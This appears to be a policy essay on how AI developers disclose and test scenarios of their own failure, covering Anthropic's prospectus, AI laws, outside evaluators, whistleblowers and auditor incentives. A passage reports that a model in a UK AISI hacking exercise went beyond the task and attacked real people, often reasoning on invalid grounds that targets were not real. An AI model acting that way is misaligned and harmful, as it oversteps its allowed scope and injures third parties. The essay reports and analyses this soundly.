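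Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of aligning Anthropic's models as mostly routine. Shortly before the filing, according to The State of AI, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at over 10 percent. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The company was gloomier with investors than with policymakers, but less gloomy than Hubinger, who was giving a personal estimate that the company need not adopt.

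### Boilerplate and the changes that matter

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). When a company warns about everything, investors learn little about which danger its managers fear most. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic's filing listed catastrophe alongside the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres.

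Risk factors can be informative, however. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that American companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that the types of risk they disclosed matched those they faced. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their regular reports tended to have worse share returns afterwards. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Comparing a filing with the previous version can therefore help readers find new information.

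*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic paragraph about AI speeding up AI development. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, admitting to a failure it had previously described only as possible. American courts have encouraged such admissions. In 2023, an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility when it had already happened.

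The same paragraph contained a second change. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company meets if AI helps it make two years' normal progress in one. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company wrote in the first November amendment that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Eight days later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had disclosed an important safety finding under securities law before it did so in its own safety publications.

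But investors could do little with it, because Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. The company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

No official had to approve Anthropic's account of its possible failures. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Securities law requires a company to disclose its possible failures, but not to prepare for them. The disclosures did not deter buyers. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that on 17 November Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It eventually sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

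A prospectus also counts harm only as a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", describing the harm a company's products could do to everyone else. He has an interest in the idea, since he runs a register of AI harms that could supply the entries. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A law requiring a Public Risk Statement might therefore need to protect honest answers, or lawyers would word them just as cautiously.

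### AI laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Of all current AI rules, the code comes closest to requiring developers to write scenarios of their own failure. For each systemic risk, a developer must write scenarios of how its model could cause the harm. The risks must include loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and large-scale manipulation. The developer must then explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions (called "defeaters" in safety cases) under which that justification would no longer hold.

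Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law. But the developer still writes the scenarios, and the public may see only a summary. The scenarios also concern a particular model, and the code doesn't require the developer to consider whether its whole strategy could go as planned and end badly.

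California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must say how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Rules that apply only at release would miss internal use, which is the subject of Anthropic's warning about misaligned models in its own research.

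New York legislators originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor, who signed the act in December 2025, negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares these proposals, as Transformer describes them, with the existing rules.

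| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Own-failure scenario | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use | Yes, for each model's systemic risks | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, publication of a framework and risk summaries | Fines for breaking the framework or misleading the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No, largely publication | Fines |
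| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | None reported, and no binding safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | None reported | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | None reported | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions |

A regulator that can refuse approval could demand a scenario in which a developer's own strategy fails, even if the law does not mention one, much as the Fed demanded better analysis from Citigroup. Liability gives a developer a financial reason to imagine its own accidents but does not prescribe how. That reason weakens for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for them. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

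Nobody can yet say whether any of these laws has prevented harm, because they are too new and the developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the laws required them. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to change the plans of a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, which takes in that much in about eight minutes. An order to delay a model could cost the company far more.

### Testers who need an invitation

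Outside testers can find failures in a company's model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to attack people through software they relied on.

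Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The institute's researchers found similar results in other companies' models. These findings are excellent material for a developer writing a scenario in which its own safety training fails.

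The institute also had its own set-up to explain. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. An evaluator in that position has a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own set-up, and the developer has a reason to do the reverse. The institute and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in October, so readers could check each against the other.

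By then the institute was losing access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The institute had published its first report on the July incident five weeks before the news about Mythos 5.1. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing the institute. A developer could reasonably have worried about the security of the tests. A bank, by contrast, cannot skip its supervisor's next test even if it disliked the last report.

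METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, had much better access for its review of the August one. Anthropic had stated publicly that development had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, as Zinner reports. Both statements are true, but few readers of the public one would have guessed that the factor was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

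Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. This compromise works well for facts about existing models but less well for forecasts about future ones, which the redactions covered. Anthropic based its November decision about the threshold partly on such forecasts, so outsiders know what it concluded but can't tell whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

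### Scenarios written outside the companies

Outsiders can imagine a developer's failure without inside access. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the fictional American company OmniAI is about to release a powerful model that anyone can download and modify. Because the company worries about misuse, it withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent and adds new protections against malicious changes.

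The plan works at first, and the protections hold even after volunteers build their own version of the missing software. Then a research group breaks the protections without making the model less capable, and uncensored copies spread online, where nobody can recall them. OmniAI issues urgent warnings, but few people heed them. Criminals use the copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

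In this detailed scenario, the company follows its own safety plan, and the plan fails because of a weakness in it. None of the developers' documents examined earlier contained anything similar. OmniAI's managers could have used the story to ask what they would do the day after the protections broke.

CFG has also explained how it chose its futures, which few scenario writers do. Its team listed 25 factors, such as whether a method exists to keep very capable AI aligned with its developer's goals, and reduced them to nine. Treating each as either true or false gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into types. Outside experts commented on the choices.

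That process removed some important futures. One of the 16 factors left out of the final nine was a leading company crossing a threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards, at which point it should pause. CFG left this out partly because it was unclear whether the company would find a way to continue. Ten months after CFG finished collecting material, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so this was one of the most useful futures to think about.

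CFG also left out futures in which people can freely download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policymakers. That makes sense for a book of warnings, but it biases the set towards bad outcomes, just as a developer's interests bias its scenarios towards good ones. The scenarios are also dated, since the one with OmniAI has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which did not happen. No developer has to read the scenarios or respond to them.

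### Staff who disagree

Employees know the most about how a developer's plan might fail. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the American securities regulator. Most of the employees they could identify were fired, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of cases. Protection from dismissal may therefore matter less than a reward large enough to make up for a lost career.

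Fraud is easier to report than a mistaken strategy because it breaks a law. A researcher who believes that the company's safety plan will fail may have no violation to report. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting certain safety staff who reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Anthropic lists a policy for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and protecting the people who report them.

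In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

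Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In the letter, the three also deny being the source of a leak to the press. They argue that if normal conduct one month can become grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

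The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI does need confidentiality, and developers would probably show evaluators less if any employee could decide what to hand over. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to remove people whose findings it disliked. The best evidence would be the dated, written rules on sharing information with METR and the messages that supposedly broke them. OpenAI could show both to an independent reviewer without publishing them.

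Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not have protected him. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so the law does not cover what an employee reports to it. Legislators who want outside evaluators to find a developer's weaknesses could extend the law to cover reports to approved evaluators.

The dismissals may also affect OpenAI's own planning. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, and Korbak had co-written its safety strategy. Experiments suggest that sincere dissenters improve a group's thinking more than people assigned to dissent. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI will find it harder to learn how its strategy could fail if the remaining staff keep their doubts to themselves, as the three fear.

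### Outsiders' own interests

People whose job is to look for failure also benefit from finding it. A government institute can justify its budget with alarming results, and a think tank will get more attention for predicting disaster than for predicting a quiet decade. Many donors to AI safety groups already believe that the danger is great. METR's agreement that the July models were low-risk is reassuring partly because it went against that incentive.

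Evaluators may feel a stronger pull towards the developers. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access to unreleased models and has accepted free use of them. A critic who loses that access can no longer do the work. People also move between evaluators and developers. Before joining OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the UK institute, Balesni had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Such people understand the technology far better than a generalist inspector would, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to soften their criticism.

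An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such arrangements can matter. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial they ran with the state regulator, involving 473 factories. In about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate reports.

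Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The new rules made them about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But it does show that new rules can make outside auditors much more honest without changing their character or technical skill.

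A government could apply the same design to AI developers by collecting a fee from each, assigning evaluators at random and guaranteeing them access. A second team would repeat some of the tests. The government could also ask evaluators to write the most believable account they can of how the developer's plan would fail, a task pollution auditors never had. A second team couldn't verify that account by measurement, so the regulator would have to judge it by whether the developer could answer it.
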